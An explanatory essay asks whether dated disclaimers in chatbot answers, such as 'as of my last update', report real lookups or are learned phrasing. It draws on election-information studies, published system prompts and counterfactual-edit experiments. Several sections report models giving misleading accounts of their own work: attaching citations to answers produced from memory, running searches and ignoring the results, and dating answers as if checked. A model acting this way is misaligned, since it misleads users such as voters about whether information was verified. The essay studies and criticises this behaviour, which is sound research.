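# Do "as of" disclaimers in AI answers report a check, or are they learned phrasing?

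## What "as of" statements say

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers often include phrases like "as of my last update", "as of October 2026" or "please check for recent changes". A *currency caveat* is wording that dates an answer or warns that it may be out of date. A person who writes "as of Monday" has usually looked something up on Monday, but a language model can produce the phrase with or without a lookup.

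That leaves two possibilities. A caveat is *check-based* if its content depends on the result of a *currency check*, meaning an act such as a search or database lookup that could show whether the answer still holds on the date in question. It is a *stock caveat* if the model produces it as habitual phrasing, whether or not the answer still holds.

Take a question whose answer changed. Early in 2026 Arizona moved its primary election from August 4 to July 21. That June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), asked six chatbots for the date. Meta's Muse Spark gave August 4, which is an *outdated answer*: correct once, wrong on the day of the question. Here are four replies that a chatbot might have given on June 15, 2026:

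- "As of my last update, the primary is on August 4."
- "As of June 15, 2026, the primary is on August 4."
- "The primary is on August 4, but this may have changed."
- "I checked today, and the primary is on July 21."

"As of my last update" limits the claim to some point in the past, so it can be literally true even if Arizona's primary has since moved. But the reader doesn't know when the last update was, and the word "update" suggests that somebody checked the entry for Arizona. Training doesn't involve reviewing individual facts in this way. If a chatbot names the month, the reader can at least work out how much time has passed.

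The statement beginning "As of June 15, 2026" is a false claim about the present. Its wording is also the most likely to suggest a check, because people usually attach a date to information from that date. A bank balance "as of June 15", for example, comes from the ledger on June 15. But the reply includes no mention of a check, and the election date can come from a much older source than the current date does.

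"This may have changed" is hard to fault but not very useful, because it would be just as true if Arizona had not changed its primary. Some readers will infer a specific reason for doubt, such as a bill before the legislature. Others have seen the sentence so often that they skip it.

"I checked today" reports an act, which an observer can verify by finding out whether a search ran that day. The date in the reply and the claim to have checked it can be wrong independently. July 21 could be right even if no search ran, and a search that did run could have turned up an old page.

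### Where a model's dates come from

Developers build a chat model in stages, and dates enter at each of them. In *pre-training* the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes the mix for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. The collection has to stop somewhere, and the date that a developer or a model gives for that stop is the *stated cutoff*. (The date after which a model's measured knowledge of a subject falls away, the *effective cutoff*, can differ from it.)

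Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models in the ISD test. Arizona moved its primary during the ten months between that cutoff and the test. Gaps of this size are normal. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, June 9, 2026 as its release date, and June 9, 2027 as its earliest retirement date. The training data was therefore more than four months old at release and will be more than sixteen months old by the earliest retirement date.

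Next, in *post-training*, the developer trains the model further, partly on example conversations, so that it behaves like an assistant instead of only continuing a document. The model's manner comes largely from this stage, including how it opens an answer and when it adds a warning. If the examples pair questions about officeholders or deadlines with "as of my last update", the model can learn to produce the phrase whenever a question resembles those examples. Whoever wrote the examples could not have known which facts would later change.

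When someone opens a chat, the model also receives a *system prompt*, which is instructions that the developer places before the conversation. It may include today's date and the stated cutoff. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, partly to supply recent information such as the company's current models and products. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which outside software uses to call the model. The same model may therefore have today's date in one product and no date in another.

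The ISD results seem to show this problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in three. A model that has the year wrong can't reliably write "as of today". De la Fuente and colleagues reached both models through an API, and they caution that API requests may not include the system prompts used in the consumer products. A missing date would explain the wrong year, but they don't report whether their requests included one.

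Search tools are the remaining source of dates. The model issues a query, and software fetches results and adds their text to the conversation, where the model can use it in its reply. This is how a model with an August 2025 cutoff can correctly give a date that Arizona set in 2026. But a model with a search tool doesn't always use it. The ISD team enabled web search throughout and still received some answers with no citations, probably because the model had not searched. Among the uncited answers to ordinary voter questions, only a third were complete.

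### Why a model without tools cannot see a later change

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights $\theta$. The probability that it gives a particular reply $r$ is $P(r \mid \theta, c)$, where $c$ is all the text in the conversation, including the system prompt. This probability depends only on the weights and that text.

Two versions of Arizona could be identical up to August 2025, after which one moves its primary early in 2026 and the other leaves it on August 4. A model whose training data ended in August 2025 has the same $\theta$ in both. If a user in each version types the same question under the same system prompt, $c$ is the same too. The model then gives every possible reply with the same probability in both places, so the caveat "This may have changed" is equally likely whether or not the date moved.

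News can still get in through $c$, for example if a user pastes an article about the new date or the developer mentions it in the system prompt. Some changes are also predictable, such as the end of a governor's term or the expiry of a law that sets its own end date. A model with today's date in its prompt can calculate that ten months have passed since its cutoff and take into account that states sometimes move primaries. A warning on that basis is a forecast about facts of this kind. It may be sensible and useful to the reader, but it isn't based on any news from Arizona.

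### Four dates behind one phrase

"As of" must be followed by a date, and there are at least four it could refer to. Suppose the chatbot did search on June 15 and found a hypothetical county voter guide from October 2025 that still listed August 4.

| What the date marks | In the example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Today | June 15, 2026 | That the answer holds now, provided that current evidence lies behind it |
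| The training cutoff | August 2025 | That the training data could include text up to then |
| The source's publication | October 2025 | That the county gave this answer at the time |
| The moment of retrieval | June 15, 2026 | That the search tool returned this text on that day |

Today's date and the retrieval date are the same here, so they are easy to confuse. "As of June 15, 2026, the county guide lists August 4" accurately describes the search. Without the words about the guide, the sentence becomes a false statement about the election. The useful date for the reader is the guide's publication date, October 2025, which shows that the guide came out before the change.

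Old pages like the invented guide are a practical concern. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated PDFs and for pages from earlier elections that are still live on official sites. Lists that grow over time can also become outdated. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on who was running for various state offices. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races. In Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and filing was still open, every written answer about the race from either service was incomplete. A list of candidates can be complete when a website publishes it and missing two names a week later, so readers need to know its publication date.

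An answer can already be outdated at the model's training cutoff. Arizona voters whose ballot signature fails to match have a few days to fix the problem. A temporary law for the 2024–2026 elections changed the limit from five business days to five calendar days. In the ISD test, every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the older limit at least once. That includes Sonnet 4.6, even though the temporary law already applied to the 2024 elections and the model's training data ran to August 2025. Adding "as of my last update" would not have made the answer correct, because the older limit was no longer in force at the stated cutoff either.

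### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

Voters ran into this problem before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common election questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took the wording from popular Google autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

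Error rates depend heavily on which questions a study uses. States United, which covered three states and a short list of routine questions, found no factual errors in 402 responses from January and February 2026. The previous autumn, it had found error rates of 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT. The ISD team chose its ten states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute. It judged 6% of English answers to ordinary voter questions outdated and another 6% inaccurate. Gardner's 13.9% combines those two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers had once been right.

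None of the three publications counts how often answers warn that they may be out of date, so they don't show whether the voters most at risk would have received a warning. A warning is informative only if it appears more often on bad answers than on good ones. At Gardner's rate, 139 of every 1,000 voting answers are bad, meaning wrong or outdated. If a chatbot adds "this may have changed" to all 1,000, a reader who sees the warning still faces a 13.9% chance of a bad answer. If it instead puts the warning on 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, which are invented figures, about 111 bad answers and 86 good ones carry it. An answer with the warning is then bad 56% of the time, and an answer without it about 3.5% of the time.

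The ISD study comes closest to providing the missing count. It describes "false certainty" as a recurring pattern in which models often gave definite answers about recently changed rules without mentioning that the rules might have changed. The study gives no figure for this pattern, and one would be hard to derive from its categories because it groups hedged answers with incomplete ones. It counts an answer as outdated if it presents old rules "as current guidance", and it is debatable whether "as of my last update, the primary is on August 4" does that.

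A developer can also connect a chatbot to a source that people keep current. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. If a deadline comes from that source, "as of October 20" could reflect work someone did that week. But the phrase could also combine a date from the system prompt with a deadline from year-old training data, and a voter could not tell the difference from the phrase alone. A record of what the software did would help. The ISD team logged whether each response involved a web search for five of its six models, and it offers the full dataset to researchers on request.

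## What counts as a currency check

A log like the ISD team's shows that a search ran, but not that the caveat depends on it. Suppose a chatbot searches for Arizona's primary, gets back a page about polling hours, and writes "As of June 15, 2026, the primary is on August 4" from memory. The date of the search in the log would match the date in the reply, even though the search contributed nothing to the answer.

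A caveat is check-based if it meets four conditions:

1. *Occurrence*: a check ran.
2. *Reach*: the check could have revealed a change.
3. *Dependence*: the caveat would have differed if the result of the check had differed.
4. *Scope*: the caveat claims no more than the check covered.

Dependence applies to the whole dated statement, not just the "as of" phrase. If a chatbot's search on June 15 finds that a primary is on July 21, it may write "As of June 15, the primary is on July 21". If the search finds August 4 instead, the chatbot may write the same sentence with that date. The words "as of June 15" stay the same, but the primary date changes with the search result. If the search fails, the chatbot should drop those words too, because it has nothing from June 15 to report.

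An observer can determine occurrence from a tool log and judge scope by comparing the log with the reply. Reach and dependence are harder to establish because they concern what would have happened if the election date or the search result had been different.

### The sensitivity condition

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has a well-known condition of this kind. Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, discusses beliefs that are true by luck. In one example, he has good evidence that one of two people in his office owns a Ford. That person doesn't, but the other one, a stranger, does. His belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported, yet he doesn't know it, because he would have believed it even if nobody there owned one. Nozick therefore requires that if a proposition $p$ were false, the person would not believe it:

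$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p)$$

Here $B(p)$ means that the person believes $p$, and the boxed arrow means "if the first were the case, the second would be". Philosophers call this the *sensitivity condition*. Nozick adds a second condition, that the person would believe $p$ if it were true, and says that a belief meeting both "tracks" the truth.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version of the condition that applies to one method of forming the belief. This matters for chatbots because they can get a date from memory or from a search. If Arizona had left its primary on August 4, a search of the state's website would have returned that date, but the model's memory would have been the same.

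A fact can cause a true belief without giving the believer knowledge. Nozick imagines a person floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. The belief is true, and the tank is part of its cause, but the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief. A chatbot's caveat can have the same defect. Suppose a developer's software adds "verified today" if and only if the search tool runs. The search causes the caveat, but the words are the same whatever the search returns.

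A caveat is based on a check only if the search result varies with the fact (reach) and the caveat varies with the search result (dependence). In their introduction to a volume on sensitivity, Becker and Black describe something close to reach when they write that knowing $p$ requires a method that can tell the situation where $p$ is true from the one where it is false.

Which errors a check must be able to rule out depends on the surroundings. Nozick considers a man who identifies a barn by sight while driving through the countryside. If papier-mâché copies stand all over the area, he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of a copy. Copies in another country make no difference. For election dates, outdated pages play the role of the copies, and the ISD team's advice to look for old PDFs on official sites suggests that those sites still carry some. A search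 that can't tell an old page from a current one is a weak check in those conditions.

Sensitivity has critics as an account of knowledge, and Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa defend a rival called *safety*, which roughly means that the person could not easily have been wrong. Safety would be a poor test for caveats, because it measures how reliable an answer is and not whether the answer rests on current information. A chatbot that writes "As of today, the capital of Arizona is Phoenix" from memory could hardly be wrong, so its answer is safe. But it would have written the same sentence if the capital had moved last week, so its answer is not sensitive.

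### Changing the result and running the model again

A researcher can test whether an "as of" caveat depends on a search result by changing the result and running the model again. If the caveat stays the same after an edit that should have altered it, it probably did not depend on the result.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) makes such edits to intermediate steps that models write themselves. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into the answer, so every edit has exactly one correct consequence. In a chemistry-grading task, for example, the model marks checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. Qwen 3 8B marked seven items true for one student and gave a 7. The researchers changed one of those seven items to false, left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and had the model continue from the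 edited checklist. The model then gave the correct grade, 6.

Models often failed this test. The team ran twelve open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families on four benchmarks. In the fact-checking benchmark, a model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. On average, the verdict matched the model's own answers in about 72% of cases before anyone changed an answer, but it matched both before and after the change in only about 49%. Nearly a third of the verdicts that matched at first therefore failed to match after the change.

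This is probably because the models didn't need the checklist. They averaged 82% accuracy on this benchmark without one, so a verdict could agree with the checklist without being based on it. Searches have the same problem. A model may look up a fact it already remembers, find that the page agrees, and give the answer it would have given anyway.

However, the original evidence stayed in the prompt, so a model that kept its verdict may have been following that evidence rather than the edit that contradicted it. Telling models to prioritize the edited checklist gave small and inconsistent improvements. Models also struggled partly because they had to apply the rule themselves. When they only had to pass the checklist to a tool that computed the verdict, the 23-point gap on fact-checking shrank to 3 points or less for every model tested this way. None of the twelve models is a current frontier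 model, and the team switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test that is closer to a currency check. They replaced a value such as a date with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. This happened in 1.2% of the cases they could classify for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory still included a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe how this can happen when a model writes the answer first and then attaches a passage that looks close enough.

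Qwen2.5-7B gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may reject an edited date because it looks absurd, so a test of caveats should use plausible changes, such as replacing August 4 with July 21.

The edit also has to change every copy of the fact. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that deletes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that step to isolate that document's effect. But if ten results all list July 21, deleting one may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the ten together. Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited the passages but not the passages' titles, and the measured rate of answers from memory roughly doubled.

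### Four origins of a caveat

These experiments scored answers and citations, not caveats, but an observer can make the same edits and see whether the caveat changes. If the caveat stays the same, it may still have come from one of three other places.

The simplest explanation for an "as of" disclaimer is habitual phrasing, which produces stock caveats. Another is a date copied from the system prompt. The agent prompt in *ToolAnchor* (2026), for example, has a slot labeled "Current date:". Copied dates can be useful. "Today is June 15, 2026, and my training data ends in August 2025" is true if the prompt is right, and readers can learn from it that the training data is missing the last ten months.

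A caveat can also come from *an estimate* of how much the model knows about a subject or how fast the fact changes. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) uses a simple scale for the speed of change. Answers to fast-changing questions typically change within a year, answers to slow-changing ones change over several years, and the rest never change. The scale works less well when the pace depends on circumstances. The date of a primary election may stay the same for years, then become uncertain when a legislature considers a bill to move it. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, labeled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and found that language models have more trouble when context changes the need for recent information.

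Models seem to respond to how quickly facts change. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) gave eight frontier models search tools and asked for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as veteran actresses for a jury when a likely candidate had just died. When the models used their own search at high reasoning effort, accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower than when the researchers asked directly whether the person was alive. The gap was 15 points for people who had left public office, probably because officeholders change routinely and models are more inclined to check them. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that models grading other models' answers deferred more to the supplied reference answer when the fact was a fast-changing one. That could be because models remember such facts poorly, or because they estimate how quickly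 the facts change.

The remaining origin is *a check*, and a caveat is check-based only if it has this origin. Parts of one sentence can have different origins. In "As of June 15, 2026, the primary is on July 21", the first date may come from the system prompt and the second from a search.

### Hard cases

An "as of" caveat can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Bertrand Russell's example of a person who reads the time from a clock showing noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Similarly, a chatbot might write "As of June 15, 2026" out of habit, without checking, before giving a state's primary date. If the state has kept its old date, the sentence is true, but the chatbot would have written the same thing if the state had moved its primary. A grader who looks only at the answer will pass it, which is why some experiments score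 support separately from correctness.

A caveat attached to every answer is usually stock wording, but it can report a real check. Suppose a service looks up each question in a state database and adds "checked today against state records" to the answer. Users see the same words every time as long as the database works. A failed lookup shows whether the words depend on the lookup. If they still appear, they are stock wording, even though the service does search the database.

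A model can run a search and ignore the result. For dependence, the result has to be able to change what the model finally writes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares a thermometer with a monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift, but whose alerts everyone ignores. The monitor has reach, but nothing depends on it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found similar behavior in language models. They tested whether models would endorse outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for. When the athlete's current Wikipedia page was in the prompt, qwen3-8b still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases. The page did have some influence, since in the failed cases the new club ranked higher at intermediate stages of the model's computation before the old one overtook it near the end.

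Other failures come from a shallow search. On August 8, 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website for his name, received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim with a citation to an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1. The search results may well have shaped the answer, but the search was too narrow. Searching for the old CEO's name is likely to find old pages about him, and the model opened nothing that could have corrected them. In the athlete test, when gemma-4-31b had to find the page among search results, it endorsed the old club in 14 of 50 cases and opened no page in any of the 14. It made no such errors when the page was in the prompt.

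An unused result is different from one that confirms what the model already believed. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that zoom in on parts of an image. They classified 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on one benchmark as "Calling Without Looking", often because the model was confident before the first zoom. To measure a zoom's effect, they swapped the returned detail for another part of the same image. This shows whether the detail helped, but not what the model would have done with a detail that contradicted its belief. A search that confirms July 21 still counts as a currency check if finding August 4 would have changed the reply.

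Search tools may also rely on old copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed pages on their own servers and then asked AI search services about them. OpenAI's service, running gpt-5-mini, began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's with claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's with grok-4.3 gave outdated ones for a day or more. A day-old copy is recent enough to show that a primary was rescheduled in the winter, but not that a polling place moved this morning. If the copy dates from October 2025, "As of June 15, 2026" gives a later date than the search can support. "As of October 2025" can be a modest caveat based on a check, since the copy could have revealed a change up to that month. The chatbot needs to know the copy's age to write this. Anthropic's fetch tool reports a retrieval time, but the other services returned none in these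 tests.

Finally, a chatbot may check only one of the five claims in an answer. Phukan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, and it recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum without checking whether it was open. The museum is closed until October 2027, as the same model found when the researchers asked about it directly. Suppose a model looked up only the first stop in a five-stop itinerary. "Current as of today" at the top would be based on a check for only that stop. The chatbot could fix this by putting the caveat next to the stop it checked.

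### Two mistaken arguments

The conditions help to locate the error in two common arguments. One takes a date as proof of a check:

1. The reply gives the current date, June 15, 2026.
2. The model's training data ended in August 2025, so the date came from somewhere else.
3. Whatever supplied the date also supplied current evidence about the primary.
4. Therefore the model checked the primary date.

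The second premise is close to right, since a model would rarely guess the exact day. The argument fails at the third premise, because a system prompt can supply the date without supplying anything else. Walters and colleagues put the date in every prompt, including the one about PayPal's CEO. A log of a search about the primary would support part of the argument, but it would show only that the search happened.

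The opposite argument dismisses every caveat that has no search behind it:

1. The log shows no search.
2. Without a check, the caveat can't depend on whether this particular fact has changed.
3. A caveat that doesn't depend on whether this fact has changed is empty.
4. Therefore the caveat is empty.

The log may be incomplete, for example if the developer's software looked up the date and placed it in the prompt before the model ran. If there really was no check and no news in the conversation, the second premise holds. The third is false, because a forecast about this kind of fact can still be informative. Suppose that 30 of 100 fast-changing facts have changed since a model's cutoff, but only 2 of 100 slow-changing ones (both figures are invented). If the model runs no search but adds a warning to every answer about a fast-changing fact and to no others, answers with the warning are outdated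 30% of the time and answers without it 2% of the time. Readers can then use the warning to see which answers are most likely to need looking up. A warning such as "I haven't looked this up, and states sometimes move their primaries" is true and useful, and it discloses that no search was run.

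## How training and prompts produce the wording

A developer can get a caveat about how current an answer is by asking the model for one. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude apps. The one for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 16, 2026, gives the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the end of January 2026. Under this prompt, the model should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from today's date, which the app fills in. When asked about current news, such as who holds an elected office, the model should give its latest information, acknowledge that this may be outdated, and direct the user to web search.

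The type of question triggers this caveat. If a user asks who the governor of Arizona is, the model should warn that its answer may be outdated, whether the governor resigned last week or is still in office. Someone at Anthropic reasonably predicted that officeholders would change and wrote that into the prompt, so the model gives the warning without checking whether the governor has changed.

Another rule in the same prompt does concern checking. If a user claims that something happened after January 2026, the model should neither agree nor disagree, because it can't verify the claim with the search tool off. When the model follows this rule, its reply truthfully reports that no check took place.

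Anthropic reuses this part of the prompt from model to model. The prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, contain nearly the same sentences with different dates. For Opus 4.6 the date is the end of May 2025, although Anthropic's help page says that model's training data ends in August 2025. The gap is probably deliberate. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff separately, though both are June 2026. If Opus 4.6 writes "as of May 2025", it is giving a date that Anthropic chose, about three months before its training data ends.

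Anthropic also rewrites the instructions while a model is in use. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a page from the Indonesian edition of its documentation, contains the prompt as it stood on November 9. The prompt keeps the January 2026 cutoff and the officeholder rule, but the passage is about half as long as in April. The new prompt could explain a change in the wording of Opus 4.7's caveats that autumn, even if the model had not been retrained.

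The prompts for newer models contain the same officeholder rule. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), also revised on November 9, gives a cutoff of the end of May 2026. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September 1, gives the end of June and adds that the model should say so when it states a web address, figure, name or fact it can't verify. In a chat without search, the model can follow this rule only by estimating how well it remembers the fact.

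The Opus 5 prompt has a stricter rule for questions about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. The model should look up the product's label, and if it can't search, it should not give a number from memory. The officeholder rule, by contrast, lets the model answer from memory and add a warning.

### What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic notes that for current models it publishes only one version of the system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. A model could check whether its information is current only when search is on, so the published prompts contain the caveat rules for chats where the model can't check.

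The evidence about the other versions is weak. An unofficial page titled *Claude Opus 4.7* reproduces what it describes as a leaked prompt from April 17, 2026, for a chat with search available. The prompt requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. It is unclear where the page's text came from. However, two of its passages, on the model's default stance and on finding tools, are missing from the version Anthropic published in April but appear in similar words in the November version. This makes the rest of the page more believable but doesn't confirm the search rule.

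If the rule is real, Opus 4.7 would have run a search before writing "as of today" whenever it followed the rule. But none of these documents reports how often the models comply. The ISD study of voting questions can't show this for Sonnet 4.6, because it tested that model through the API, not the Claude apps.

### Facts that developers add to the prompt

A developer can also put the fact in the prompt. Anthropic's February 2026 prompt for Opus 4.6 included the facts that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election, was the current president, and had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. It's not obvious why the model needed them, because its stated cutoff was four months after the inauguration.

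In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) suggests that the model denied Trump was president because of its cutoff date and because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic left the lines out of the Opus 4.7 prompt, which Willison attributes to that model's later cutoff. This is his explanation, not Anthropic's, but the dates fit it. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which has a cutoff of August 2025, already lacked the lines in February, twelve days after the Opus 4.6 prompt that included them.

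With the lines in place, "As of February 2026, Donald Trump is the president" would have been true and based on current information, but the model would have been repeating what the prompt's writer had supplied, without checking it. If someone else had become president, the prompt would have been wrong until somebody at Anthropic edited it.

Anthropic handles a similar problem more carefully in the Opus 5 prompt. It suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Both events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic describes them in the prompt with their dates. It also tells the model that the situation may have changed since and to look for newer information if it can search. If the model includes the dates and this caveat in its answer, the reader knows when the events happened and has a reason to check for changes. Without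 them, the reader can't tell that the information comes from a notice in the prompt.

### The wrong cutoff in GPT-5.4

Anthropic's prompts show what a developer asked for, but the date in the prompt is usually roughly right, so a model that states that date could be copying the prompt or repeating something from training. Distinguishing between the two requires a prompt that conflicts with the training data.

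This seems to have happened by accident with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user named dmarkin reported that the model gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. According to another participant, OpenAI's documentation gives August 31, 2025, fourteen months later. When dmarkin asked whether the system prompt mentioned a cutoff, the model answered yes and gave June 2024 again. It also declined to "state reliably" facts from after that date. The prompt was OpenAI's own, which dmarkin says is present even in API requests where the developer has written a separate one.

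This is a natural experiment, because no researcher planned the mismatch between the date in the prompt and the date when the training data ended. The model repeated the date in the prompt. A third participant could get news from as late as June 2025 out of the model without web search. If that's right, "as of June 2024" understated how recent the training data was, whereas most errors with currency caveats make an answer look more recent than it is.

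The evidence comes from an undated forum thread. One other participant reproduced the behavior and promised to raise it with the team, and the thread records no fix. Nobody ran GPT-5.4 without OpenAI's prompt, so the model might have given June 2024 anyway. The model's description of its own prompt is not strong evidence either, because models can be wrong about such things. Still, copying is the simplest explanation for a match between the date in the prompt and the date in the reply when the documentation gives a different one. (Whether a declared cutoff also changes what a model claims to know is a separate matter, which controlled experiments have addressed.)

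### Two current years in one model

A model can also name a year when its prompt contains no date. That year has to come from training, which can leave a model with more than one answer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two tests to find which year models treat as current, one based on grammar and the other on a direct question.

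For the grammar test, the model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If it treats 1960 as the past, the next word should be "was" or "were". For a year it treats as the present or future, the next word should be "is", "are" or "will". The team ran through a range of years and compared the probabilities of the two groups of words. The year that the model's grammar implies is the first one in the range for which the past forms are less likely:

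$$y_{\text{tense}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

This worked well on 13 *base models* (models that have been through pre-training but not post-training), including versions of Pythia, Llama 3 and OLMo2. On average, the year implied by the verb tense was 0.85 years (about ten months) from the end of the training data. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.71 years. Other sentence patterns gave consistent results, including some that put the verb before the year.

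The tense-implied year seems to reflect how people write about years in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trains its OLMo2 models in two stages and publishes the data. Between the first and second stage, the tense-implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller OLMo2-1B and from 2022 to 2024 in OLMo2-7B. Counts of how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the data shifted in the same direction, from 2020 to 2024 for the exact phrase used in the test.

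After pre-training, OLMo2-1B had no settled answer when asked directly for the current year, even though its verb tenses already pointed to 2023. The team used ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year that begins with the year. The model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%.

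That changed with *supervised fine-tuning*, the first step of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Afterwards all ten prompts produced 2023, and the average probability rose to 60%. The later steps made little difference.

The examples could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions consistently or by teaching it a particular year. To find out which, the team repeated the fine-tuning with edited data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, nine of the ten prompts still produced a year, and it was 2021 each time. But its probability was 19%, compared with 47.5% for the year given by a control model trained on the unedited examples. When they instead added 200 to all the four-digit numbers, the model gave the current year as 2223. Consistency therefore came from learning to follow instructions, and the years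 in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

### Separate mechanisms

The two years also seem to come from different processes inside the model. For the grammar test, van Adrichem and colleagues ran OLMo2-7B on two prompts with different years, copied a small part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the verb tense changed to match. Copying one number's worth of information, at the position of the year in the prompt, was enough to change the tense at many successive stages of the computation. The same procedure failed on a randomly initialized model, and copying a random part of the activity did not change the tense. The researchers compare this to how models recall a country's capital, with the year in place of the country and the tense in place of the capital.

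The results were less clear when the researchers asked the model directly for the date or year. They tested four wordings of the question, including "What is the date today?" and "What is the current year?", switching off parts of the model a few layers at a time and measuring how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered were similar across variants of one wording but differed from one wording to the next. Often the first position in the prompt had the most influence, even if the word there had nothing to do with time.

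The result doesn't prove that the direct question has no common mechanism, because switching off whole parts of a model is a blunt method and the team tested only one model, with seven billion parameters. But it fits the fine-tuning experiments, which suggest that the stated year is a fairly superficial habit from post-training.

### Attempts to change the year

If the model had a single notion of the current year, changing it in one place should change it everywhere. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change it in versions of OLMo2-1B by putting a sentence such as "The current year is 1988" in the system prompt, by fine-tuning the model on examples with shifted years, and by editing its weights directly. They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, with prompting and eight with the other methods.

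| Method | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | Matches the target in 94.6% of cases | Matches in 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Matches one of eight |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Matches all eight | Stays between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | Stays at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

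The prompting figures come from a model fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt. A control model without that training stated the target year in only 50.7% of cases. Reading the date from the prompt is therefore partly a learned skill, and a developer can't assume every model has it.

The 1.7% figure shows that the prompt had very little influence on verb tense, but it isn't an estimate of how often a deployed model will use the wrong tense. The year implied by the model's verb tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt contained, so the model was bound to miss nearly all of the 351 target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250. A real chatbot only needs to move its current year forward by one or two years.

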